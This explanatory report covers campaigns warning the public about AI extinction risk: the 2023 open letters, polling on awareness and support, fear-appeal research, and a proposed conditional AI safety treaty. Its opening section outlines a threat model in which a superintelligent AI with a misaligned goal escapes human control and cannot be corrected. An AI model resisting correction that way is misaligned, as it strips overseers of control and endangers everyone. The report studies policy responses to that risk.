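# Warning the Public About AI Extinction Risk to Win Support for Regulation: What Has and Has Not Worked

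## How public warning is meant to lead to regulation

AI existential risk is the risk that artificial intelligence causes human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Since 2022 a group of non-profits has tried to warn the public and lawmakers about this risk and to win support for rules that would reduce it. Their proposals range from a national regulator to an international treaty that would halt the most advanced AI work. Nearly all of these organisations assume that people who learn of the risk will want governments to act, and that governments will then do so. Researchers have tested some parts of that assumption far more than others.

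The usual argument for the risk starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across almost all tasks. Barten and Meindertsma, who lead two of the campaign groups, wrote a version for general readers in 2023. AI research is a task too, so an AI as capable as people could improve AI, and the improved system could improve it again. Nobody has established where that loop would stop. If it produced a system far more capable than people, that system would pursue whatever goal its makers had given it or training had accidentally left in it. If the goal clashed with human interests, people could no longer stop or correct the system, a situation known as loss of control. The system could cause extinction without malice, just as humans have wiped out many species as a side effect of growing food. The argument assumes that alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals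 match what people want, is still unsolved when such a system arrives.

Many people in the field doubt this. Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, compared the debate to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920", as quoted in a TIME article by Barten's group, the Existential Risk Observatory. A commenter on Barten and Meindertsma's article criticised its chess analogy, in which humanity faces a superintelligence as an amateur faces a grandmaster. The commenter argued that intelligence alone doesn't settle the outcome, because the weaker player can win if the stronger one plays without a queen. Another reader answered that the AI would also have the advantage in speed and knowledge. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) notes that research on catastrophic risk often meets scepticism from experts. Still, the *FAQ* of AI Impacts, a research group, reports that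 AI researchers it surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, for the chance of an outcome on the scale of extinction. Even 5% is far above the risk regulators would accept from a power station, so someone who expects things to go well can still take the warning seriously.

### The two letters of 2023

The warning reached a mass audience in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for a public and verifiable pause that covered every key developer, and for a government moratorium if the labs did not quickly agree to pause. It also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power,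 audits, and liability for harm. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) stressed that the letter did not seek a ban on all AI research or on systems already in use.

By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. It raised fears of propaganda and lost jobs as well as of machines that might "outsmart, obsolete and replace us", though its main text did not use the word "extinction".

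On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a ..." The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, also signed, but no leader of Meta did.

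The organisers deliberately kept the statement to one sentence. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes their preamble, which explains that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a succinct text might get them talking. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction* (2023), they also hoped to move the subject further into the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can raise in politics without seeming extreme. Keeping the statement short meant leaving out policy, so the head of an AI company and a supporter of a total ban could both sign it without agreeing on any rules.

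### From awareness to law, link by link

Within days, the research group Rethink Priorities showed the sentence to 2,407 US adults and adjusted the results to match the population. An estimated 59% agreed with it and 26% disagreed. In the same poll, the median respondent put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 15%, the most common answer was about 1%, and 68% worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives. So a public can endorse the warning even though many of its members think extinction is unlikely and worry little about it. Campaigners who want a law therefore have several things to change, and a message can change one without affecting the next.

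Campaigns to warn the public usually start with awareness. The Existential Risk Observatory, which Otto Barten founded in Amsterdam in 2021, measures it by asking people to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within a century. Anyone who writes AI, robots or computers counts as aware, but "technology" is too vague to count. Among roughly 300 US adults on Prolific, an online survey panel, 7% counted as aware in December 2022 and 34% in August 2026. The question never mentions AI, so it doesn't prompt people to name it. The measure is also strict, since a person who fears AI but fears nuclear war, pandemics and climate change more counts as unaware. With 300 respondents, the sampling error on the latest figure is about five percentage points either way, and the Observatory itself calls the method rough. It is still better than the group's 2021 proposal to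 count newspaper articles that mention existential risk, which wouldn't show whether readers had taken in the message.

Perceived likelihood is the probability that people give to extinction from AI when asked. Their answers depend heavily on the form of the question. When Rethink Priorities asked US adults for a percentage in June 2023, only about 13% gave exactly zero. The mean was 26%, well above the median, because a minority gave very high answers. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey that offered a scale of verbal options, an estimated 66% of US adults chose "not at all likely".

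Concern means how worried people say they are when a question names the risk. These figures run high because the pollster raises the subject. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites polls in which around 60% of people say that loss of control concerns them. This is compatible with the 68% who hardly worry, because that question was about daily life.

Support means agreeing in a survey with a stated policy, such as a regulator, a pause (a temporary halt to the development of the most capable AI systems) or a ban. Rethink Priorities cautioned that people who agree with the extinction statement may not back any particular measure, and that others may back a measure while rejecting the comparison with nuclear war. The Observatory has likewise found that some people who count as unaware support a government-mandated pause, which does not fit well with a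 theory in which awareness comes first. The size of the majority also depends on the policy. PauseAI's *Polls and surveys* lists one British poll in which 83% wanted companies to prove their models safe before release, and another in which a little over 60% supported a treaty with a global ban on superintelligence, though neither poll required respondents to give anything up.

Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people care about or vote on. Pollsters measure it by asking people to rank problems or to name the most important one. The Seismic Foundation, a communications non-profit, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, and respondents placed AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, regard this low salience as the main obstacle to regulation. They cite political science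 research finding that elites and institutions decide policy on low-salience issues, and that what the public wants matters much less. On that account, majority support for regulation can go years without affecting policy.

The next step is pressure on lawmakers. Voters write to their representatives or choose candidates based on the issue, and campaigners ask for meetings. One can count the letters, the meetings and the politicians who take a public position. Some groups, including ControlAI, skip several steps by briefing lawmakers directly. Lawmakers also face pressure not to regulate. Trippenbach and colleagues point to new super PACs, American committees that can spend without limit on elections, which aim to elect legislators who will avoid regulating AI.

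Of the steps from public warning to regulation, the passage of a law is the easiest to observe and the hardest to explain. Barten has argued that low awareness is a major reason why bills such as SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, fail, because people don't solve problems they don't see. But low awareness didn't stop the state legislature from passing SB 1047 in 2024, when the Observatory's own awareness figure was about 15%, though it may have made it easier for the governor to veto the bill.

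Vaccination research gives some reason to expect the effects of public warnings to shrink on the way to regulation. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages had more effect on attitudes and information-seeking than on the intention to get vaccinated. Only one of the reviewed studies measured behaviour, and it found that a flipchart with a fear appeal led to no more tetanus vaccinations than one without.

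### Why the warning comes with a policy

A fear appeal tries to persuade people by describing a threat, and a warning of extinction is a very clear example. The most influential account of when fear appeals work is the extended parallel process model, which Witte (1992) developed in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* from earlier work by the psychologist Howard Leventhal.

In the model, a person who meets a warning first judges how bad the threat would be (severity) and whether it could happen to them (susceptibility). If the threat seems trivial, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they then judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended response would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). *The Effects of Perceived Threat and Efficacy* (2021), a study of students during the pandemic, gives everyday versions of all four: COVID-19 is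 a serious illness, I might catch it, distancing prevents its spread, and distancing is easy.

People who see a serious threat and a workable response try to deal with the danger, which Witte calls danger control. People who see the threat but no workable response try to deal with their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or turning against the message. Witte calls this fear control, and campaigners risk causing it when they warn of human extinction without saying what can be done to prevent it.

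In theory, attaching a policy such as a pause or a treaty to the warning can supply response efficacy, provided the audience believes the policy would work. Barten and Meindertsma respond to readers who doubt this because they think that market forces are too strong or that rival countries will never coordinate. Self-efficacy is harder to supply, because no citizen can pass a treaty, only sign, write, donate or vote. The Center for AI Safety's sentence presented a threat without a remedy like the one in the pause letter.

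*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) tested the theory by pooling 248 samples, with 27,372 participants in total, from experiments that showed one group a more frightening message than another. The average effect across attitudes, intentions and behaviour was *d* = 0.29, where *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores (the standard deviation). If scores follow a bell curve, about 61% of the people who saw the more frightening message scored above the comparison group's average, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. The average effect was 0.43 for messages with a statement about efficacy and 0.21 for messages without one.

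Fear appeals with efficacy statements had about twice the effect of those without, but those without still worked. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no condition under which fear appeals reliably backfired, which counts against Witte's prediction that fear backfires when people feel unable to act. They also found no gain from raising fear from moderate to high, though only 21 samples allowed that test.

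Peters, Ruiter and Kok are less optimistic in *Threatening communication* (2013). They included only studies that varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured actual behaviour. In the six studies that qualified, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31). Six is a small number, but these studies have the right design, whereas the gap between 0.43 and 0.21 comes from comparing different experiments that may have differed in other ways.

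Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, offer the most useful refinement for AI campaigns. Across 158 comparisons, they separated assurance that the recommended response works (response efficacy) from information about people's own ability to act (self-efficacy). Fear appeals had an effect of 0.35 on intentions and behaviour when they included response efficacy, and 0.18 when they left it out. Self-efficacy information made no detectable difference (0.29 with it, 0.31 without). This is encouraging for treaty campaigners, because the assurance that seems to matter, that a treaty would work, is the one they can most plausibly give. However, only one experiment in the collection had varied the two kinds of efficacy separately, so the difference between them is less certain than the number of comparisons suggests.

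The larger problem is that this research mostly covers subjects unlike AI regulation. Four fifths of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín analysed concerned health, where the person who takes the advice gets most of the protection. A voter who supports an AI law gets no protection unless the law passes and works. The nearest topic in their data is the environment, where the effect was close to zero, at 0.06. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect of 0.24 for environmental and social topics, based on 13 samples, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.45. Neither result is strong evidence about AI, but both are reasons not to assume that the health average applies to it.

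Trippenbach and colleagues raise a different worry, that talk of extinction makes people defensive because it reminds them of their own death. They rely on terror management theory, which holds that people protect their self-esteem and worldview when they think about dying. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several predictions from that theory and confirmed none. Messages that used the word "death" still had a positive effect when researchers measured it the same day, though a smaller one than messages that avoided it (0.16 against 0.34, with overlapping margins of error). Mentioning death may weaken a warning somewhat, but the pooled evidence doesn't show that it makes the warning ineffective.

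### Who asks for what

An ask is the action or policy that a campaign requests from its audience. The main organisations agree on much of the diagnosis but differ over the ask, including when a halt should begin. In the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out*, a pause begins once AI safety institutes judge the risks unacceptable. PauseAI wants the halt to come first, with safety proven afterwards.

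| Organisation | Main ask |
|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory | A Conditional AI Safety Treaty, with a pause when risks become unacceptable |
| Center for AI Safety | Priority for extinction risk on a par with pandemics and nuclear war; its 2023 statement names no rule |
| Future of Life Institute | In 2023, a six-month pause; since 2025, a ban on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public backing |
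| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | An international agreement to halt work towards superintelligence |
| PauseAI | A treaty that pauses the training of the most powerful AI systems until developers can show they are safe |
| ControlAI | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI and a ban on superintelligence |
| Seismic Foundation | No single rule; more public demand for regulation, raised through concerns such as jobs and children |

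### Kinds of evidence

Different tools reach different links in the chain, and each has a characteristic weakness.

- Before-and-after tests put the same questions to the same people around a message, usually with no comparison group, so a rise may be a demand effect: participants giving the answer they think the researchers want.
- Randomised survey experiments assign people by chance to different messages or to none, but mostly record what they say minutes after a single exposure.
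- MaxDiff rankings, in which people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling of a few messages, show which message beats which and leave open whether any of them changes minds.
- Opinion polls can follow a whole population for years, but cannot tell what caused a change, and their figures move with the wording.
- Campaign records count signatures, views and sales, with no sign of what the same people would have thought otherwise.
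- Records of briefings and laws reach the end of the chain, but campaigners compile many of them, and many other forces act on the same vote.

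## The Existential Risk Observatory and its proposed treaty

Otto Barten trained as a physicist and sustainable energy engineer, then built and sold a start-up for charging electric cars before he turned to AI. In 2014 he watched a talk by the futurist Anders Sandberg on how humanity might die out. According to Pledge Times' *Is humanity dying out due to AI?* (2023), he was surprised that there was no public debate on the subject. He founded the Existential Risk Observatory in May 2021, and the founders paid for it themselves at first. Its stated aim was to reduce the risk of human extinction by informing the public debate, and it chose newspapers over social media as its main channel.

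In 2021, Dutch national newspapers and magazines ran seven articles on existential risk and AI without the Existential Risk Observatory's involvement. The group added two, in De Telegraaf and Het Parool, beating its target of a 25% increase. To get them published, it recruited academics as allies, hired a freelance press officer and wrote to journalists who were already interested. By the following year it had concluded that most persuasion happens in person, among columnists and other opinion leaders who then inform everyone else, so it also held drinks where researchers and journalists could talk.

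By November 2024 Barten could list four articles in TIME, about 20 other media items in two years, and four debates that brought researchers such as Bengio and Russell together with journalists and members of parliament. The group timed some events to come just before the international AI safety summits. Barten estimated that $35,000 would fund two leading articles and ten supporting ones, $20,000 an event, and $18,000 a policy paper. The Observatory had enough money left for about five months. It also surveys public awareness and does some research, including a benchmark for AI takeover that Barten announced in January 2026.

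### Why awareness should lower the risk

The group's mission statement, which London Futurists reproduced for a webinar, starts from the belief that "being aware of a problem is the first step towards solving it." The Observatory originally expected awareness to bring more talent, funding and institutes into the field, widen the range of people working on the risk, and lead people who already knew of it to give it higher priority. It did not list laws among the expected results. The early newspaper articles called for modest steps from the Dutch government, such as more AI safety research.

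Regulation became central in August 2023 with Barten's *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment* (2023). Barten argued that making one powerful AI safe isn't enough, because somebody else can still build a dangerous one. He saw three ways to prevent that. A safe superintelligence could stop all others from being built, for instance by destroying the chips they need, which people in the field call a pivotal act. Defensive AI could turn out to be reliably stronger than hostile AI. Or governments could control who gets the hardware and data for advanced AI. Barten noted that the leading labs weren't planning a pivotal act, and he expected attackers to have the edge over defenders, so he put his hopes in regulation. He added that a government able to deny advanced AI to almost everyone could also deny it to the leading labs, which would amount to a pause.

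A reader objected that alignment would reduce the risk, because an aligned AI could help detect and prevent dangerous ones. Barten answered that only a state could lawfully use an AI to stop other people from building theirs, so regulation would still be necessary. This is a reasonable case for regulation but a much weaker one for public campaigning, since scientists who brief officials might in principle secure the same rules without most voters noticing. Barten mentions public awareness only near the end of the essay, where he says its rise makes him more hopeful that governments will coordinate in time.

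Campaigning can also do harm. In 2021 the Existential Risk Observatory considered whether talk of extinction might cause panic, depression, passivity or political polarisation. It looked at how social media users had responded to earlier articles and decided the danger was small. This is weak evidence, since people who turn away from a subject rarely post about it. In 2023 the group lost an ally over the warning. Barten and Joep Meindertsma, the founder of PauseAI, helped to start a Dutch petition asking politicians to take control of AI development. Marleen Stikker, a technology philosopher who directs the institute Waag Futurelab, agreed with 80% of it but refused to sign because it used the term "existential risk". Stikker saw no scientific evidence for extinction by AI and thought the idea distracted from disinformation and discrimination. Many well-known politicians and writers still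 signed.

### From a pause to a conditional treaty

The Observatory's proposal has changed a good deal since 2023, when Barten and Meindertsma wanted governments to ban training any model likely to exceed GPT-4. Officials would identify such models by how much computation their training required, and would adjust the limit as algorithms became more efficient. The US and the UK could act at once because the leading labs were there, and other countries could join by treaty. Training above the limit could resume only after researchers had decisively solved alignment.

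The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI Policy Proposals* (November 2023) put the limit at about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps in a computation). It proposed 14 other measures alongside the pause, among them training licences, outside audits, a ban on research likely to make frontier AI more capable, and referendums on whether anyone should build superintelligence. It also conceded that nobody yet knew how to keep a pause in place for more than a few years.

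A year later the group proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty in TIME. It wrote that many people find an immediate pause politically unpalatable, since human-level AI may still be far off and AI can do a lot of good in the meantime. But a single breakthrough might bring human-level AI within a few months of training, too fast for governments to start negotiating then. To deal with both problems, countries would sign the treaty now but halt training only when AI gets too close to loss of control.

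The idea comes from "if-then commitments", which Bengio, Hinton and many others recommended in a 2024 policy paper in *Science*. A developer or government promises in advance to respond in a certain way if tests find a certain dangerous capability. Some companies have already made such promises. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* (2026) describes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires additional safeguards as its models reach set thresholds of capability and risk. But companies can change their own policies. Under the treaty, public institutes would judge whether a model has the dangerous capability, and states would be obliged to carry out the agreed response.

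A conditional treaty is attractive for a campaign because supporters would give up much less today than under a pause. Even someone who thinks loss of control is impossible could sign it, believing that the halt would never come.

### How the treaty would work

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the existing proposals and sets out the treaty's provisions. The signatories would have to include the US and China. The rules would ideally cover private and public developers and both military and civilian models. Nobody would be exempt, though some rival plans allow exemptions. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), for example, proposes a global cap on computing power and a multinational consortium that could build the models forbidden to everyone else.

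The treaty would cover only models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Training computation is a rough guide to capability, and officials can track it because it depends on specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. Scholefield and colleagues leave the threshold to the AI safety institutes, the public bodies that the UK, the US and several other countries have set up to test advanced models. Other proposals set very different thresholds. PauseAI's is 10²⁵ FLOP, while one from ControlAI is 10²¹ FLOP, ten thousand times lower. The institutes' choice would therefore largely decide how many developers the treaty affects.

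The institutes would then test each covered model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. They could also demand a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk stays below a set level. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security against theft and how it manages risk.

If the institutes judge that a model poses an unacceptable risk, whether from loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use, the signatory states must ensure its development stops. The TIME article had proposed a broader halt to "any potentially unsafe training" within a signatory's borders. The difference matters if a competitor is a few weeks behind with a similar model, because stopping a single project would then gain very little time.

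The threshold for unacceptable risk is also unclear. The TIME article suggested that developers show a loss-of-control risk below, say, 0.002% per year, which it described as the threshold society accepts for nuclear reactors. The 2025 paper cites an American goal for reactor core damage of less than 0.01% per year, a limit five times as high. Damage to a reactor core is also far less serious than human extinction. The 0.002% limit applies to each model separately, so fifty models at the limit, with independent risks, would together carry a risk of about 0.1% per year, or nearly 10% over a century. Nobody can yet measure the probability of loss of control anywhere near this precisely.

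To check compliance, Scholefield and colleagues would combine several methods, which they rank by feasibility. Customs records and financial intelligence, which can trace shipments of chips, are the most feasible. Remote sensing is next, such as satellite and infrared images that reveal large data centres. Inspections are harder, and here they cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which inspectors can visit when a member suspects another of cheating. Chips that report their own location or activity are the least feasible and need more research. Cloud companies would also have to identify their customers and report how much computation each customer uses.

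The provisions include no penalty for a government that ignores a finding. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and a share in AI's benefits the most promising incentives for joining.

### Where it could fail

The treaty depends on tests that detect danger early enough. Scholefield and colleagues admit that nobody knows how to make such tests valid, reliable and comprehensive, and they quote the UK institute's view that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The Observatory's 2023 proposals also warned that extinction risk can arise while a model is still in training. Testing at intervals during training partly addresses this, provided that capabilities grow gradually between tests. The TIME article gives the possibility of a sudden breakthrough as a reason to sign early, but such a breakthrough could also mean that the halt comes too late.

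The treaty is unclear about what happens when the tests are inconclusive, which with today's methods would probably be most of the time. The paper says that institutes "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But the next sentence requires a pause if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on the institutes. If developers must prove safety, the treaty comes close to an immediate pause for the largest models, whereas if institutes must prove danger, developers can carry on until they do. Governments could sign the same text with opposite expectations, so this seems a more serious gap than the missing compute figure.

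The Observatory chose the safety institutes to assess models because they are public and therefore independent of the companies. But they are part of governments, and the treaty would have them assess military models. Scholefield and colleagues also expect that an institute may get deep access only to models from its own country. The US would then have to trust China's verdict on Chinese models, and vice versa, because satellites can find a hidden data centre but can't show whether a safety report is true.

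All this assumes that the two countries would sign. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* (2025), an opinion article by the Observatory in the South China Morning Post, argues that they might. Each government hesitates to regulate because the other could pull ahead, and a treaty would remove that fear by binding both at once. It would also replace America's one-sided controls on chip exports with limits on equal terms, so China would gain something by signing. The existing network of safety institutes leaves China out, which the article argues has to change.

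Diplomacy has moved slowly. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recounts that at talks in Geneva in May 2024, the US sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into trade and politics. Official engagement on AI safety then stopped for two years. In May 2026 the two presidents agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, questions the common assumption that a deal is impossible, and suggests that American labs feel the most pressure from one another. The treaty looks less far-fetched than it did in 2024, but agreeing to talk is still far from letting foreign inspectors into a data centre.

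### How it compares with the alternatives

| Ask | What sets it off | Who decides | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional treaty | A finding of unacceptable risk | AI safety institutes | The model concerned, or all unsafe training |
| Immediate pause | The agreement itself | Regulators decide when it ends | Training above a fixed limit |
| Ban on superintelligence | The agreement itself | Signatory states | Work that leads towards superintelligence |
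| Licensing | A plan to train a large model | A regulator | Training without a licence |
| Slower pace | Company commitments, later governments | Companies, with outside evaluators | Nothing; progress slows |

An immediate pause avoids the problem of a late trigger, because officials only need to measure computation and don't have to judge whether a model is dangerous. The main objection is political, since people would give up real benefits to prevent something that many of them doubt will happen. Barten and Meindertsma replied that measures which look unrealistic can gain support quickly once people understand the danger. Since they wrote, companies have trained models far more capable than GPT-4 without a catastrophe. That doesn't prove the next model is safe, but anyone who proposes a new limit now has to explain why it is set at the right level.

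The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, wants a halt that lasts until superintelligence would be safe to build. Its report *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers several possible futures, including light regulation like today's and a standoff in which countries sabotage each other's AI projects. It finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all of them except "Off Switch and Halt", in which countries gain the ability to stop dangerous AI work and then do so. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, answers the complaint that a halt would throw away AI's benefits by arguing that people would keep today's safe applications. Verification is a bigger difficulty, because a dangerous model needs fewer chips as algorithms improve, and inspectors would have to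 find ever smaller projects for as long as the halt lasts. Restricting research on algorithms would slow these improvements, but research ideas are much harder to police than data centres.

A country can set up a licensing regulator without a foreign partner. Licensing also settles inconclusive cases, because a developer may not train a model without a licence. The usual objection is that a national licence does not bind foreign competitors. Scholefield and colleagues describe one response, proposed by Robert Trager and others, in which an international body would certify countries that enforce the standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. This would give other countries a commercial reason to join, but only if the certified group included large enough markets.

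The mildest proposal came from the industry itself. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that work on preventing the risks can keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Under his plan, companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, 2026). Amodei thought that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too, Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but said the details needed work (The Business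 Times, *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*, 2026).

Some of the plan's supporters can carry out part of it without a new law. But Amodei stressed that pacing doesn't mean halting, and Musk doubted that research would slow at all. Antitrust law may also prevent rivals from agreeing to slow down together. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks why the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing it. Amodei did ask for government involvement, and in November he proposed principles for AI laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz still considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for a company racing to superintelligence.

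Geopolitics is an obstacle even for this modest proposal. Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake, and supports tighter restrictions on its access to advanced chips, whereas the Observatory would give up such restrictions in exchange for equal limits. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026), President Trump rejected a slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the essay an attempt to curb China's AI. If neither government would accept slower progress, it would be harder to persuade them to accept a treaty that could stop a project altogether. Embedded evaluators could still improve the treaty's chances, since they would give outsiders practice at the close inspection it requires.

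### Uptake, and a test nobody has run

No government is known to have adopted the Conditional AI Safety Treaty or proposed it in negotiations. The recorded interest comes from people who already worked on similar ideas. In the comments on *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* (2024), a contributor to *A Narrow Path*, a rival plan from people around ControlAI, offered to help develop the treaty. Several researchers gave the Existential Risk Observatory comments on the 2025 paper, though the group noted that these researchers don't necessarily share its views.

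No published study appears to have tested the Observatory's combination of an extinction warning and this treaty. Its surveys measure awareness, and some included questions about a government-mandated pause, which would require greater sacrifices and take effect sooner. The group has been cautious about public support. In December 2025, Barten wrote in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* that he thought a majority for regulation aimed specifically at extinction was still unlikely. A proper test would randomly assign people to read the warning, the treaty proposal, both or neither, and then measure whether they support the treaty and whether they think it would work. The second question matters because, in research on fear appeals, warnings had more effect when they came with an assurance that the remedy works, and people may doubt that a treaty that depends on unproven tests and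 Chinese cooperation would work.

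## Before-and-after tests of articles, videos and talks

The Existential Risk Observatory tested its main tool, the newspaper article, before it proposed a treaty. In December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT came out, Alexia Georgiadis ran ten online surveys for the group. In each, 50 adults from the US or the Netherlands answered the same questions before and after seeing a single article or video. Seven surveys used articles, including a 500-word explainer in Vox and three pieces in Dutch newspapers. The other three used videos: one showing Elon Musk's warnings, one by the YouTuber PewDiePie, and a CNN report about Stephen Hawking.

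The study used two indicators. For "Human Extinction Events", the group's usual awareness question, Georgiadis counted a participant's awareness as raised if they ranked AI higher among the likely causes after the article or video, or named it only afterward. For "Human Extinction Percentage", participants estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction within a century. Any increase counted as an effect, and a decrease counted as no effect.

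On the ranking, awareness rose in 40% of participants on average, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the item. The mean estimate of the probability of extinction from AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. If all ten items worked equally well, chance would typically produce a spread of about 20 percentage points with only 50 people per item. The actual spread was 38 points, so some items probably worked better than others.

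Real articles and videos differ in many ways at once, so a test like this can show which one worked best, but not why. The CNN report did especially well, and one commenter on *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023), Barten's post about the study, credited Hawking's reputation as a genius. Another commenter pointed out that an unremarkable CNBC article was also mostly about Hawking, and that most of the CNN report was an interview with the documentary filmmaker James Barrat.

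The same problem affects the comparison of formats. Videos had a larger effect than articles, by 4.8 points on average, but all three videos were in English and three of the seven articles were in Dutch. The gap could reflect the country or the famous people as much as the format. Women moved 4.3 points more than men, and people with a bachelor's degree moved 3.0 points more than people with other levels of education. The study also tested age, country and field of work, and with five traits there is more than a one in five chance that at least one will pass the usual threshold for significance by luck. The result for women passed a stricter threshold but the result for education didn't, so the education result is less reliable.

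### Outlets, trust and length

In April 2023, soon after the open letter that called for a pause, the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the test with seven new items and 350 Americans, again 50 per item. This time it also asked participants to rate their concern from 0 to 10.

| Item | Participants whose awareness rose | Change in mean extinction estimate (points) | Change in mean concern |
|---|---|---|---|
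| The Economist, on how to stop AI going rogue | 52% | +8 | +1.5 |
| CNN, Stuart Russell on why labs must pause | 48% | +9 | +1.5 |
| CNBC, Gary Marcus on a six-month pause | 48% | +9 | +1.3 |
| TIME, Eliezer Yudkowsky on shutting AI down | 48% | +11 | +1.3 |
| TIME, Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy on uncontrollable AI | between 30% and 48% | +4 | +1.3 |
| Fox News article, an AI "godfather" on extinction | about 30% | +4 | +0.9 |
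| Fox News video, the White House on AI concerns | about 30% | +8 | +0.7 |

The group attributed these differences to trust. More than 80% of participants had at least some trust in The Economist, CNN, CNBC and TIME, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox News surveys. Across both rounds, items from more trusted outlets generally raised awareness more, although a Washington Post article raised it far less than its trust rating predicted and a CNN item far more.

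Trust may well matter, but this is weak evidence for it because each outlet carried different content. CNN and CNBC featured professors arguing for a pause, while the Fox video covered the government's response to other people's worries. The two TIME articles allow a rough check on the effect of content, because the outlet is the same. Yudkowsky's raised the mean extinction estimate by 11 points and Barten and Yampolskiy's by 4, a difference as large as any between outlets. To its credit, the Observatory reported that its founder's article came joint last on this measure. The samples are also small. The 22-point gap in awareness between The Economist and either Fox item has a margin of error of about 19 points either way. A proper test of trust would randomly assign people to see the same text under different outlets' names.

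Both studies recruited participants from Prolific, an online panel whose participants Peter Wildeford described as quite liberal and quite educated. He said 74% had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump, and advised weighting the answers to match the population. Such a panel is a poor guide to how a warning on Fox News would affect its viewers. The group replied that a small sample is enough to detect a large change. That is true of random error, but recruiting more people from the same panel would not correct its political lean.

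Longer articles tended to raise awareness more than shorter ones, and the same was true to a lesser degree of videos. The Existential Risk Observatory treated both patterns as tentative, since the Washington Post article was about as long as one in Salon but had much less effect. Prolific also pays its participants to finish, so the pattern for articles may not hold for newspaper readers, who can stop after the second paragraph.

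### From concern to a moratorium

Georgiadis's first study found wide support for government regulation among participants whose awareness rose, but no increase in support for military involvement in AI. The April 2023 surveys included two questions about a specific policy, matching the open letter's demands: whether labs should pause, and whether the US government should impose a moratorium if they didn't. Participants could answer yes, no or maybe, and the Existential Risk Observatory reported their answers in a companion post.

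Minutes after the warning, the share who said yes to a pause by the labs had risen from 24% to 39%, and the share who said yes to a government moratorium from 22% to 35%. Among people who wanted the labs to pause, support for government enforcement rose from 70% to 80%. Fox News was the exception, with fewer yes answers afterwards. The post says that most participants thought development beyond GPT-4 should stop or be considered for a pause, but that majority (73%) includes everyone who answered "maybe", and only a minority gave a clear yes.

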